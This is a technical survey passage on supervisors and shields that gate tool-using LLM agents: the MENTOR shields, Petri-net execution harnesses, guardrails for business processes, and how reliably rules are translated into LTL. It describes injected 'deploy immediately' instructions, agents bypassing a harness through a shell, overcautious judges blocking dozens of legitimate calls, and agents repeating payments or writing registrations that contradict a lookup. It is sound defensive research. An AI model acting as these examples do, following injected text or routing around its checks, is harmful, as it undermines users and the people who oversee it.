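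The travel example narrows the possibilities. The 2023 algorithm treats the environment as hostile. It works backwards from the goal, as the fixed point for obligations does, and adds one of the environment's states only if *every* result leads into the set built so far. The state after a confirmed booking qualifies, because `done` leads to the goal. The environment's state after a booking request does not, because the booking could fail and send the agent back to where it was. The algorithm therefore stops with the start outside the winning region, since a hostile booking service can refuse forever.

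MENTOR nevertheless marks useful calls from the start, so it must use a more lenient environment unless its graph leaves out failed bookings. That omission seems unlikely, since its rules distinguish a booking attempt from a confirmed booking.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers one alternative. Its shield for learned policies, STARs, which MENTOR adapts, has two modes. "Sure" winning treats random outcomes as if an adversary chose them. "Almost sure" winning keeps them random and requires success with probability 1. An agent that keeps trying to make a booking meets this requirement if each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of success. This is a form of fairness, because the probability that every attempt fails is zero.

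The remaining possibility is a cooperative environment, in which one helpful sequence of results is enough. The payment example separates the three, if early settlement by the bank is one of the results that the game includes:

| Environment | Can the agent guarantee a booking that may fail? | May it schedule a payment before approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | No |
| Random | Yes, with probability 1 | No, because the bank might settle first |
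| Cooperative | Not guaranteed, but a successful trace exists | Yes, because approval might come first |

The travel example fits both the random and cooperative rows, but MENTOR's definition of "safe" matches only the cooperative row, so that is the best reading of the published description. On that reading, the test for unsafe calls resembles the safety chip's search for a path to an accepting state. MENTOR would allow the early payment, and its safe states would not form a winning region against uncontrollable events. The progress marks would still help by showing how the agent could succeed, but following them would not guarantee success.

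The distinction probably matters little for many rules in the benchmarks. For example, if a manual requires a distance check before a booking, only the agent's own call can break the rule, so the shield refuses the same call under all three environments. The distinction matters when a call creates an obligation that the tools may later make impossible to fulfil.

Another limit is that MENTOR's environment moves only in response to a call. To represent a bank that settles a payment between the agent's calls, a modeller would have to include the settlement in some call's result. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to games in which both sides move at once, but MENTOR does not use this extension. In the paper's example, a robot must enter a marked area while a second robot is outside it. The second robot can counter any fixed choice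 of direction, so the first has to choose at random.

### Advice in text and changes to tokens

MENTOR has two ways to act on its marks. One is the prompt shield, which works with any model. When it blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests another call. When it allows a call but obligations remain open, it adds a reminder to the tool's result.

The token shield also changes the probabilities of tokens, so it needs access to them. It masks a token if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names, and it boosts tokens that continue a progressing call:

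`new weight = old probability + η × b`

In the experiments, η is 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the progressing call. MENTOR then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the distance is known, but the model gives a 90% probability to checking it again and 10% to booking. With b = 1, the weights are 0.9 for checking and 0.6 for booking, so the probability of booking rises to 40%. If the agent checks the distance again, b becomes 2 and the probability rises to 55%. At b = 3 it is 64%. The chance that the agent still hasn't tried to book after three calls is about 10%, compared with 73% without the boost.

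STARs uses similar counters, and Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded run from the winning region satisfies its rule, either surely or with probability 1. The proof does not carry over to MENTOR, because STARs changes the probabilities of whole actions and eventually removes those that fall below a threshold, while MENTOR changes the probabilities of individual tokens and its formula has no such threshold. MENTOR also restricts each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before running it.

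MENTOR also cannot guarantee that the agent will complete the task. It encourages completion by refusing `done` while obligations remain open, but on the MANTRA benchmark it stops refusing after 25 calls, and the agent can make at most 40. On AgentOrca both limits are 200, so MENTOR refuses an early finish throughout the run, but the run still ends at 200 calls even if obligations remain open.

In one of the paper's cases, the token shield helped where the prompt shield did not. Llama 3.1 8B had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the manual required it to check the food supply before giving any food. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to give milk and suggested the check, but Llama made other calls, tried the milk again, and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it could not write the forbidden call. It checked the supply, found cheese, and gave it to the patient.

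### Results on MANTRA

MANTRA tests whether agents follow procedures. *MENTOR* uses 191 tasks from four MANTRA domains: office operations, a medical setting called Sneaky Sasquatch, and versions of the retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. It runs each task five times, and its main measure, Pass^5, is the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. Each cell below gives Pass^5, in percent, with no shield, with the prompt shield and with the token shield. The first two scores come from a comparison of labelers. The third comes from a second comparison, in which the prompt shield scored within two points of the figures shown.

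| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 21 / 38 | 7 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 34 / 36 / 57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28 / 64 / 55 | 44 / 77 / 37 | 16 / 28 / 40 | 32 / 57 / 61 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62 / 72 / 66 | 56 / 65 / 58 | 39 / 40 / 18 | 50 / 64 / 55 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 55 / 77 / 57 | 42 / 79 / 65 | 18 / 25 / 25 | 41 / 66 / 50 |

The standard errors are mostly between 5 and 8 points. The prompt shield's largest gain was in Sneaky Sasquatch, where Gemma 4 rose from 42% to 79%. In every domain, the token shield worked better for Llama and the prompt shield worked better for Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6, the stronger model, could follow the prompt shield's advice, and interfering with its tokens may have hurt its performance more than it helped.

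The gain from a shield can depend on the set of runs. In the paper's main results, Gemma 4 scores 23% in Sneaky Sasquatch without a shield and 65% with the prompt shield. Without a shield, Qwen3.6 scores 21% on retail in the main results but 39% in the labeler comparison, where the prompt shield adds one point.

The prompt shield also helped two commercial models. Each cell gives Pass^5 without and then with the shield:

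| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 / 77 | 49 / 63 | 21 / 40 | 34 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 / 72 | 58 / 72 | 23 / 26 | 55 / 64 |

GPT-5.4 mini improved by 27 points on airline tasks. Haiku's three-point gain on retail is smaller than the standard error.

Pass^5 counts a task as a success only if all five runs succeed, so an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task will have a Pass^5 of about 59% (0.9^5). On airline tasks, Haiku's single-run success rate was 67% both with and without the shield, but its Pass^5 rose from 55% to 64% with the shield because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. The share of tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded fell from 75% to 70%. That share fell in five of the eight combinations of commercial model and domain. A likely cause is a mistranslated rule or a wrong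 label, which would block the same correct action in every run.

### AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard

The researchers compared MENTOR with three other guards on the open-weight models. AgentSpec enforced rules that MENTOR's translation loop wrote for it. Progent uses a language model to write and update rules about a call's arguments. DynaGuard uses a language model as a judge. In the main results for Gemma 4 in the operations domain, Pass^5 was 72% with MENTOR's prompt shield, 62% with AgentSpec, 51% with no guard, 47% with Progent and 28% with DynaGuard.

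The single-run success rates show the same pattern across domains. These are averages over the four open-weight models, in percent:

| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| AgentSpec | 65 | 48 | 39 | 51 |
| Progent | 58 | 48 | 34 | 46 |
| DynaGuard | 36 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
| MENTOR, prompt | 76 | 72 | 48 | 65 |
| MENTOR, token | 69 | 70 | 49 | 63 |

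The recorded runs suggest why the other systems did worse. On a task like the Toronto–Chicago trip, AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy class, and five runs ended with no flight booked. Progent's rules could not refer to earlier calls. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple searches, because it wrongly required the agent to get the user's confirmation first.

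That last failure occurred partly because MENTOR's agents work without talking to a user, which puts a judge that expects a conversation at a disadvantage. MENTOR's developers say it is unsuitable for tasks that need a conversation.

Once the rules exist, MENTOR costs little per task. Its most expensive labeler cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents. In the operations domain, a Llama call took 0.59 seconds with no shield, 0.73 with the prompt shield and 2.26 with the token shield. A Qwen3.6 call took 18.96, 29.12 and 23.87 seconds, respectively. In the retail and airline domains, however, Qwen3.6 calls were faster with either shield than without one.

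### Larger gains on AgentOrca

AgentOrca is an earlier name for SOPBench, the benchmark on which Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent. The MENTOR experiments cover 51 banking tasks and 39 healthcare tasks. Each cell again gives Pass^5 with no shield, the prompt shield and the token shield.

| Model | Bank | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 76 / 43 | 0 / 85 / 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 / 80 / 63 | 23 / 92 / 79 |
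| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 / 90 / 84 | 87 / 92 / 90 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 / 80 / 67 | 15 / 82 / 74 |

Llama at first did not complete any task five times out of five, but it later did so on most tasks. Qwen3.6 already did well, so it had less room to improve. The researchers did not run AgentSpec, Progent or DynaGuard on these tasks, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement another guard would have achieved.

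They also tried a separate benchmark with a similar name, SOP-Bench, but left it out of their main results after finding a fault in its scoring. One task requires an agent to look up a patient's insurance status and pass it to a registration tool, but the scorer does not check what the agent passes. Among the Qwen3 runs that it counted as successful, 68% of those without a shield contained a registration that contradicted the lookup, compared with none of those with the prompt shield.

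### The game or the advice

MENTOR differs from the other guards in several ways: it tracks obligations, refuses to let the agent finish early, suggests specific calls, repairs arguments, and uses a language model to label text. None of its experiments removes only the game or only the advice.

The closest test of the game's effect runs AgentSpec and MENTOR on the same held-out tasks, with rules from the same translation loop. Averaged over four models and four domains, Pass^5 was 32% with no guard, 33% with AgentSpec and 47% with MENTOR's prompt shield. MENTOR did better in 14 of the 16 model-domain combinations. The translation loop alone does not explain the gain, but the test does not isolate the game's effect because the two guards also differ in their rule languages, labelers and advice.

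Other evidence suggests that the advice helped. Many failures under the other guards were stalls, in which an agent kept repeating a blocked call. The two versions of MENTOR also use the same template, yet Qwen3 scored 77% in Sneaky Sasquatch with one and 37% with the other. How the shield intervenes can therefore greatly affect the results, even when the marks stay the same.

A monitor could produce much of this advice without solving a game. For the travel manual, it could search the rules' automaton for a short path to acceptance and suggest the first call on that path, in this case the distance check. A fair test would give agents the monitor's suggestions in the same format as MENTOR's. It would also need tasks in which an early call creates an obligation that a tool can later make impossible to meet, because solving a game against a hostile or random environment would lead to different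 advice only in those tasks.

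## Supervisors with proved guarantees: the Petri-net harness and business processes

The published description of *MENTOR* leaves open how hostile its environment is. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) explicitly require their guarantee to hold for every order in which tool results, human decisions and incidents can arrive. They apply Ramadge and Wonham's control theory to the execution harness, their term for the part of the scaffold that admits or refuses tool calls. Their main example is a software-release agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human for approval and deploys the result. An attacker might hide the instruction "deploy immediately" in the issue description that the agent reads.

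### A Petri net and a spent approval

A Petri net is a model of resources and the events that use and produce them. Its places hold marks, and its transitions take marks from some places and put marks in others. (Most of the literature calls marks "tokens", which would be confused here with a language model's tokens.) A transition can fire only if every place it takes from holds enough marks. The distribution of marks across places, called the marking, is the state of the net.

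In the release agent's net, a mark can stand for an approval, a free slot in the release schedule or one unit of a call budget. Suppose that a human's approval puts one mark in the place "approved" and that each deployment takes one out:

| Event | Marks in "approved" before | Marks in "approved" after |
|---|---|---|
| The human approves | 0 | 1 |
| The agent deploys | 1 | 0 |
| The agent tries to deploy again | 0 | refused |

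If the harness stored the approval as a flag, the flag would still be true at the third step, and the agent could deploy twice on one approval. A Petri net can also represent a flag, as a mark that the transition takes and immediately puts back. Gu and Zhu call a condition "tested" if the transition puts the mark back and "spent" if it does not. The modeller chooses one of the two for each precondition. A mark can also carry data, such as a cryptographic hash of the approved patch, so that nobody can use the approval of one patch to deploy another.

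Let A be the number of approvals so far, E the number of executions (here, deployments) and m the number of marks in the place at the start. Each approval adds a mark and each execution removes one, so the place holds m + A − E marks. No place can hold fewer than zero, and therefore

`E ≤ A + m`

If the place starts empty, executions never exceed approvals. This follows from the structure of the net alone, without any search through its states.

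No finite automaton can express this rule. Suppose one with k states could. There are k + 1 sequences consisting of 0 to k approvals, so two of them, with m and n approvals (m < n), must end in the same state. If n executions follow each, the sequence with n approvals obeys the rule and the one with m approvals breaks it, but the automaton accepts both or rejects both. LTLf rules compile to finite automata, so they cannot express the rule either, unless the rule's author sets a maximum number of unused approvals or the labeler does the counting. Ramadge and Wonham used the same rule in 1989 for a factory buffer, from which machines cannot take more parts than others have put in.

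Rules that use counters are easy to enforce but can be hard to analyse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that if rules can increment and decrement two counters and test them for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. The question is decidable for a narrower language in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a constant. Gu and Zhu avoid the problem by requiring a net with finitely many reachable markings before they compute a supervisor, although the approval place itself works without a bound.

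### What counts as a use

If an approval can be used only once, the system needs a rule for what uses it up. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports a case where this mattered in an airline task. The customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the request because of a data-format error. The failed attempt had used up the confirmation, so when the agent tried again, the gate blocked it and the agent transferred the customer to a human.

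*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the opposite mistake. A user confirms a $500 transfer once. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the system records only which authorization codes have been used, it issues a new code and the money goes out twice.

They tested how often agents from three language-model families make such requests, using 282 high-risk actions. When an action's outcome was uncertain, the agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout. Their system, CapLease, ties each confirmation to a stored record and a fixed key. A retry uses the same key, and a service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. This blocked all the duplicates in the test, but it depends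 on the receiving service honouring the key.

A modeller could handle the failed booking in a Petri net by adding an uncontrollable transition, "booking failed", that returns the confirmation mark. The lost acknowledgement is harder, because the harness cannot determine which outcome to record.

### Four checks before a call runs

The harness runs a proposed call only if it passes all four of these checks:

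1. The interface can match the call to a transition that belongs to this agent.
2. A validator accepts the call's content, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The marks that the transition needs are present.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current marking.

An injected "deploy immediately" instruction fails the third check while the approval place is empty, regardless of its wording. The supervisor matters for calls that have all the marks they need but could still cause problems.

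The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable. Tool outcomes, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable, and the harness can only update the marking when it observes one of these events. Its guarantee covers which actions happen, in what order and how often, so the harness will let the agent deploy a patch containing an attacker's backdoor if the patch passes its tests and a human approves it.

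### A fixed point that leaves a way to finish

The modeller lists the forbidden markings and the terminal ones, in which a run counts as finished. The algorithm starts with the set K of all reachable markings that are not forbidden and applies two kinds of removal:

- Remove a marking if an uncontrollable transition leads from it out of K.
- Remove a marking if no path inside K leads from it to a terminal marking.

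The first removal alone gives the winning region for safety, and the second ensures that the process can still finish. The second can make the first necessary again, since a marking still in K may have an uncontrollable transition to one that was just removed. The algorithm therefore alternates between them until neither removes anything. The supervisor admits a call exactly when it leads to a marking in K.

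By Proposition 1, which Gu and Zhu adapt from Ramadge and Wonham, a safe, nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if the initial marking is still in K after all removals. In that case the computed supervisor is safe and nonblocking, and it admits every call that any other safe, nonblocking supervisor would admit. The last claim holds because neither kind of removal can delete any marking from the set that runs can reach under such a supervisor. No marking in this set is forbidden, no uncontrollable transition leads out of the set, and each marking has a path to the end inside it.

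A second case from *NOMOS* shows why the second removal matters. A language model read a retail policy and extracted a rule that blocked a list of tools until the user had been authenticated. The list included the two lookups that authenticate users, so no user could be authenticated and the tools would have stayed blocked. *NOMOS* caught this with a specific test for blocked tools that would themselves lift the block. The fixed point would also catch longer cycles, such as A waiting for B, B for C and C for A.

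As in the payment example, the result depends on which markings count as terminal. Gu and Zhu allow these to include markings where the agent has given up or handed the task to a human. If the agent can always hand the task over, every marking has a path to a terminal one, and the algorithm would accept the faulty authentication rule.

A nonblocking supervisor ensures only that a run *can* finish. Gu and Zhu show that the run will finish with probability 1 if the agent has some chance of proposing every permitted call and the environment has some chance of making every possible move. An agent that repeats a refused call forever doesn't meet the first condition.

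For processes that never end, the same requirement leads to an obliging game, in which the supervisor must win without preventing the environment from satisfying its own conditions (*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, 2020). According to *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025), these games are harder to solve than the usual games in reactive synthesis.

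### Four assumptions about the running system

Proposition 1 is about the net. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over to the real system under four assumptions, and they give failures to show that none is dispensable:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The initial marking describes the real starting state | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each real step matches the step that the harness records | The interface records the deletion of a production database as the deletion of a test copy |
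| Every unsafe real state corresponds to a forbidden marking | The modeller forgets to forbid the markings of a credential leak |
| Every consequential action and outside event goes through the harness | The agent calls the deployment service from a shell, or an incident freezes releases and the harness never hears of it |

The proof goes step by step through a run. If the marking describes the real state before a step, it still describes the real state after it, and the supervisor keeps the marking out of the forbidden set.

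Engineers can enforce half of the last assumption by sandboxing the agent and giving the tools' credentials only to the harness. Sandboxing can't enforce the other half, which concerns incidents. If the harness observes an event that the net doesn't allow at that point, it stops admitting calls and alerts a human. A late incident report doesn't trigger this alarm, because the net allows incidents at almost any point. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source of a freeze for its status before admitting a release. They consider the interface, which translates calls into transitions, the part most prone to error.

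### When permitting more causes more refusals

In a factory, an event that the supervisor disables does not happen, but a language-model agent whose action is refused receives an error message and may try again. Each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu call this the replanning loop and show that the most permissive supervisor can cause far more refusals in it than a stricter one.

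In their example, an agent at the start can go directly to its goal or enter a room. From the room, it can leave for the goal or propose a forbidden action. Let a be the probability that it proposes entering the room, and b the probability that, once inside, it proposes the forbidden action. Entering the room is safe, so the most permissive supervisor allows it. The expected number of model calls in a run is then

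`1 + a / (1 − b)`

because the agent makes one call at the start and, if it enters, needs 1 ÷ (1 − b) further calls on average to get out. A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent enter, which gives

`1 / (1 − a)`

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the agent makes 51 calls on average under the permissive supervisor, of which 49.5 are refused, and 2 under the strict one, of which 1 is refused. The ratio between the two supervisors grows without limit as b approaches 1. If each run is limited to 20 calls, the agent runs out in 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor and in fewer than one in a million under the strict one.

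Gu and Zhu therefore compute a second supervisor from estimates of what the agent will propose. When the quantity to minimize is the number of model calls, this supervisor refuses a safe call if the expected number of calls still needed to finish is higher after the call than before it. It is the most permissive of the supervisors that minimize the expected total. It permits only what the first supervisor permits, so bad estimates can make it slow but not unsafe. If the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the estimates are 0.5 and 0.99, the second supervisor needs 100 calls, while the first would have needed 2.

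This calculation assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same after a refusal. Ray shows that this is a strong assumption, because two agents can behave identically without a gate but differently after a block, with one stopping and the other trying a new violation. We therefore cannot tell from logs of ungated runs how much a gate will reduce task success. In a test with a live seven-billion-parameter agent, a gate that used a small language model as its judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. When Ray paired runs on the same tasks, a gate with a larger judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when the gate was present.

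Measured retry rates are also much lower than in the example. Without an explanation, the smallest model that Sankar and colleagues tested with LEANGUARD made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts each. In Gu and Zhu's model, this corresponds very roughly to b = 0.48. With a = 0.5, the permissive supervisor would then require 1.96 calls and the strict one 2, so the strict one would save no calls. An attacker who keeps repeating an instruction could make b much higher.

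The cost results also require the harness to hide from the agent which calls it would permit. One reason for secrecy, which Gu and Zhu point out, is that refusals can leak information to an attacker. But explaining refusals helps honest agents. When given explanations, the same small model made only 1.4 attempts per blocked action. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, structured feedback on refusals raised the number of attacked tasks that agents completed safely from 9 to 37 out of 100, and replanning guided by the reasons raised it to 55. Most deployments would probably benefit more from good error messages than from an optimal order of refusals.

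### A rollout that nobody can stop

The release agent is a better argument for synthesis. An incident can freeze releases at any moment, and no release is allowed to go live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu computed supervisors for five versions of the process. In the one-phase versions, a rollout goes live as soon as it completes. In the two-phase version, it first reaches a staging area, and the agent must make a separate call to publish it.

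| Version | Can the supervisor refuse completion? | Reachable markings | Reachable under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, freezes never end | Yes | 27 | 20 | No |
| The same, with an abort action | Yes | 28 | 20 | No |
| One phase, abort action, freezes can end | Yes | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| The same | No | 30 | 20 | No |
| Two phases, abort action, freezes can end | No | 32 | 30 | Yes |

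The one-phase process can deploy only if the supervisor can stop a rollout after it starts. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout automatically. Once the model reflects this, an incident followed by completion leads to a forbidden marking, and the supervisor cannot prevent either event. It therefore has to block every rollout from starting. An approval would then lead to a dead end, so the supervisor also blocks approval, even though that decision belongs to a human reviewer. If the model treats the reviewer's decision and the test verdict as uncontrollable too, only the six terminal markings remain in K, and the algorithm reports that no safe, nonblocking supervisor exists.

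A monitor would have allowed the rollout to start, because no freeze was in force, and reported the violation only when the release went live. The solver identifies the completion step as the cause, and the fix is to add a step that the supervisor can still block after the rollout has started. In the two-phase version, the supervisor blocks publication during a freeze and the release stays in staging.

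But in the repaired process, the supervisor refuses only one transition that has all its marks, publishing during a freeze. K contains every marking that is not forbidden, so a monitor that blocks at the last moment would refuse exactly the same calls. The game helped find a flaw in the design, but once the designers have fixed it, a simple check is enough at run time. This result assumes that publishing is instantaneous. If an incident can arrive between the check and the release going live, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

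The agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, so the process also illustrates the cost of refusals. Suppose that after the tests, but before the scan, the agent asks to deploy too early with probability h. Otherwise it proposes each available step with equal probability and something unusable 15% of the time. Forcing the scan to go first avoids the situation that prompts the early requests, but it means refusing tests that the agent proposes before the scan. It pays off if

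`1 / (1 − h) − 1 / 0.85 > 1 / 0.425`

The left side compares the average number of proposals before the second check in the two orders. The right side is the average number before the first check when only the scan is allowed. The inequality holds when h is above 43/60, or about 72%. Putting the scan first reduces the extra refusals per run from 4.4 to 1.2 at h = 0.9, and from 24.4 to 1.2 at h = 0.98. If early requests are equally likely after either check, the order makes no difference. One additional place in the net, which the scan fills and the tests empty, enforces the order.

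### A script in place of a model

Gu and Zhu used a script in place of a live language model. The script normally proposed the correct next step, but with a set probability it followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately, and 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate step too early. They ran 10,000 episodes at each injection rate tested, from 0 to 50%.

With no defence, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorized deployment even without injections, because some of the early steps were deployments. A simulated classifier that blocks injected proposals could not prevent these deployments, since they were not malicious. The harness allowed no unauthorized deployments and completed every task, but it refused about 1.5 legitimate proposals per episode.

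The approval place accounts for the zero, and a simple counter of approvals would have produced the same result. The injections were all requests to start a rollout, which the third check rejects, so the experiment never tested the synthesized supervisor. The completion rate is perfect because the script continues after every rejection, whereas a language model might stop.

### Goals and rules for an expense claim

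In the release process, one supervisor watches one agent. In other business processes, several people or programs make decisions, each with its own goal. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) ask when such agents can be sure of reaching their goals, and how to tell which of them has departed from an acceptable strategy. Their theory applies to both language models and humans.

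Their example is a claim for travel expenses. The traveller submits documents and labels the trip "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler assesses customer-facing claims and can approve them, deny them or ask for better documents. A manager approves or denies internal ones. The process rules and the goals are LTL formulas. With simplified names, one rule is

`G(choose_type ∧ internal → X ask_manager)`

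and the goals of the traveller and the manager are

`F approved`

`F(approved ∨ denied)`

The handler's goal is that well-documented claims eventually succeed and that others eventually lead to a denial or a resubmission. The environment determines whether a claim is well documented.

Every player in this game chooses a move at every step, so an agent in the expense process can guarantee that some obligations are met by acting. A supervisor in the tradition of Ramadge and Wonham is not guaranteed a turn, and *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* notes that the environment may always act first.

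De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, a central controller chooses every agent's strategy. For the expense process, it can guarantee all three goals by sending well-documented claims to the handler and the rest to the manager, who approves them. In the second, each agent chooses its own strategy under stated assumptions about the others. In the third, each agent assumes only that the others are also doing their best. An agent is doing its best if no other strategy succeeds in every situation where its own does and in at least one more. Such best-effort strategies always exist, even when no strategy can guarantee the goal.

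The guarantee in the example for the second setting needs a further assumption, such as that resubmitting documents eventually succeeds. The traveller assumes that the manager denies everything and that the handler asks for new documents whenever the old ones are poor. The paper concludes that the traveller can guarantee approval by always choosing the customer-facing route. But none of the listed rules requires the documents ever to become good, so a hostile environment could keep the traveller resubmitting them forever.

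The central controller's solution labels each trip by the quality of its paperwork, whatever the trip's purpose. The formulas contain no fact for the real purpose, so mislabelling a trip breaks no rule and the guarantee does not prevent it.

### Guardrails and bad prefixes

De Giacomo and colleagues define a guardrail as a set of acceptable strategies, such as all those that guarantee an agent's goal. The agent violates its guardrail when no strategy in the set could have produced the history so far. The breach occurs at the move that first makes this true, and the agent that made the move is responsible.

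A solver first builds an automaton for the set of all traces that acceptable strategies can produce. A history is a violation exactly when it is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of it belongs to that set. The monitor reads the history once, so its work is proportional to the history's length.

ContrAgent, the contract-based system of Xiao and colleagues, also looks for bad prefixes, but it takes them from the written rule without solving a game. In the payment example, it therefore allows the agent to schedule the payment before approval. For the guardrail, a history containing only the scheduling call is already a bad prefix, because every strategy that guarantees "no settlement before approval" waits for approval before scheduling the payment. If the scaffold ran the guardrail's test on the proposed call, it could refuse the call in time.

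### What a complexity theorem can show

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for best-effort strategies in all three settings, and for strategies that guarantee the goal in the first two. Every algorithm's worst-case running time therefore grows doubly exponentially, as it does in synthesis for a single LTLf rule. If an algorithm took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, it would take about 4 billion steps for length 5 and about 18 billion billion for length 6.

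The theorem's limit applies to every possible program. A benchmark could not establish this, because it can only show that one program is slow on the specifications tested. The theorem also shows that letting agents choose their own strategies, or settling for best effort, does not move the problem into a harder complexity class than ordinary LTL synthesis.

The theorem can't be used to predict how long a particular expense process would take. De Giacomo and colleagues note this, and add that programs can solve one problem much better than another in the same class. Their paper contains no implementation, so a benchmark would be needed to find out whether a company's real rules are tractable.

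Experiments are also the only way to learn how agents behave under a rule. Xu and colleagues found that agents repeated a call after a lost acknowledgement 58% of the time, but this rate depends on the models they tested and could change with the next release.

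## Translation errors, unobserved actions and refused agents

A controller synthesized by solving a game and a monitor that intervenes at the last moment both enforce a formula that somebody translated from English, take their facts from a labeler, and act only on tool calls. If the formula is wrong, every proof about it still holds, and an agent can still score 100% for conformance to it.

### How often a translated rule is correct

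Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck because only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal language are semantically correct, meaning that they express what the text meant. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that does not test temporal rules. Models translated descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for describing a problem's starting state and goal. GPT-4o's output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases and solvable by a planner in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. The best model fine-tuned for the task reached 34.2%.

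Newer work tests LTL directly. *LTLGuard* (2026) supports small models with a grammar and relevant examples, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests larger and more recent models.

| Work | Date | Model | Grammatical | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (PDDL) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
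| *LTLGuard* | March 2026 | Mistral-7B with support | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | May 2026 | GPT-4o with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | May 2026 | its own translator | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 with examples | – | 66.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | – | 69.0% |

The rows use different test sentences, so they do not measure progress over time. In each row that gives both figures, far more formulas are grammatical than correct, so a syntax check would miss most of the errors.

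Bayat and colleagues generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed templates and had three language models paraphrase the results. Their largest formula has 80 symbols, and the deepest nests nine temporal operators. Translation accuracy fell as formulas grew. Most agent rules are at the easy end of this range, such as `¬read W auth`, which has four symbols and one temporal operator. But on an older benchmark with simpler formulas, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 76% correctly and GPT-5.5 only 74%.

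Some of the translation errors came from the English paraphrases. A person reviewed each paraphrase that no model could translate correctly and corrected it if necessary. These reviews changed 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. A company's manual may be just as unclear, and it has no reference formula that would reveal the problem.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models handled most of its requirements well, given only a few examples. For one requirement, however, they often wrote the if-then backwards. Suppose a shop's rule is that every refund needs approval:

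`G(refund → approved)`

The reversed version is

`G(approved → refund)`

This formula allows refunds without approval and requires the agent to issue a refund once approval exists. It compiles into a valid automaton, and a solver would find it realizable as long as the controller can issue a refund whenever approval holds, so neither compilation nor the realizability check would expose the mistake.

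### Combining several translations

In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) accept that some translations will be wrong and limit how often a wrong one leads to a controller. Their system asks a language model for several translations, groups the equivalent ones and ranks the groups by size. While SELP, the robot planner that selects formulas by voting, keeps only the largest group, NL2RCtrl combines the k largest with "and". If the combined rule implies the intended one, a controller for the combined rule is correct even if none of the translations was exact.

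Suppose 14 of 20 translations of the authentication rule are `¬read W auth` and six are `¬read U auth`. With k = 2, the combined rule is equivalent to `¬read U auth`, because the strong "until" (`U`) implies the weak one (`W`). The strong version requires the customer to log in eventually, which no controller can force, so synthesis fails and NL2RCtrl issues no controller.

To choose k, Bayat and Jungers use n requirements whose correct formulas they know. Let L(k) be the number for which the system issues a controller although the combined rule does not imply the correct formula. They take the smallest k with

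`(L(k) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α`

where α is the acceptable risk. At α = 0.05, this needs at least 19 known requirements even if L(k) is zero. If no k qualifies, the system never issues a controller.

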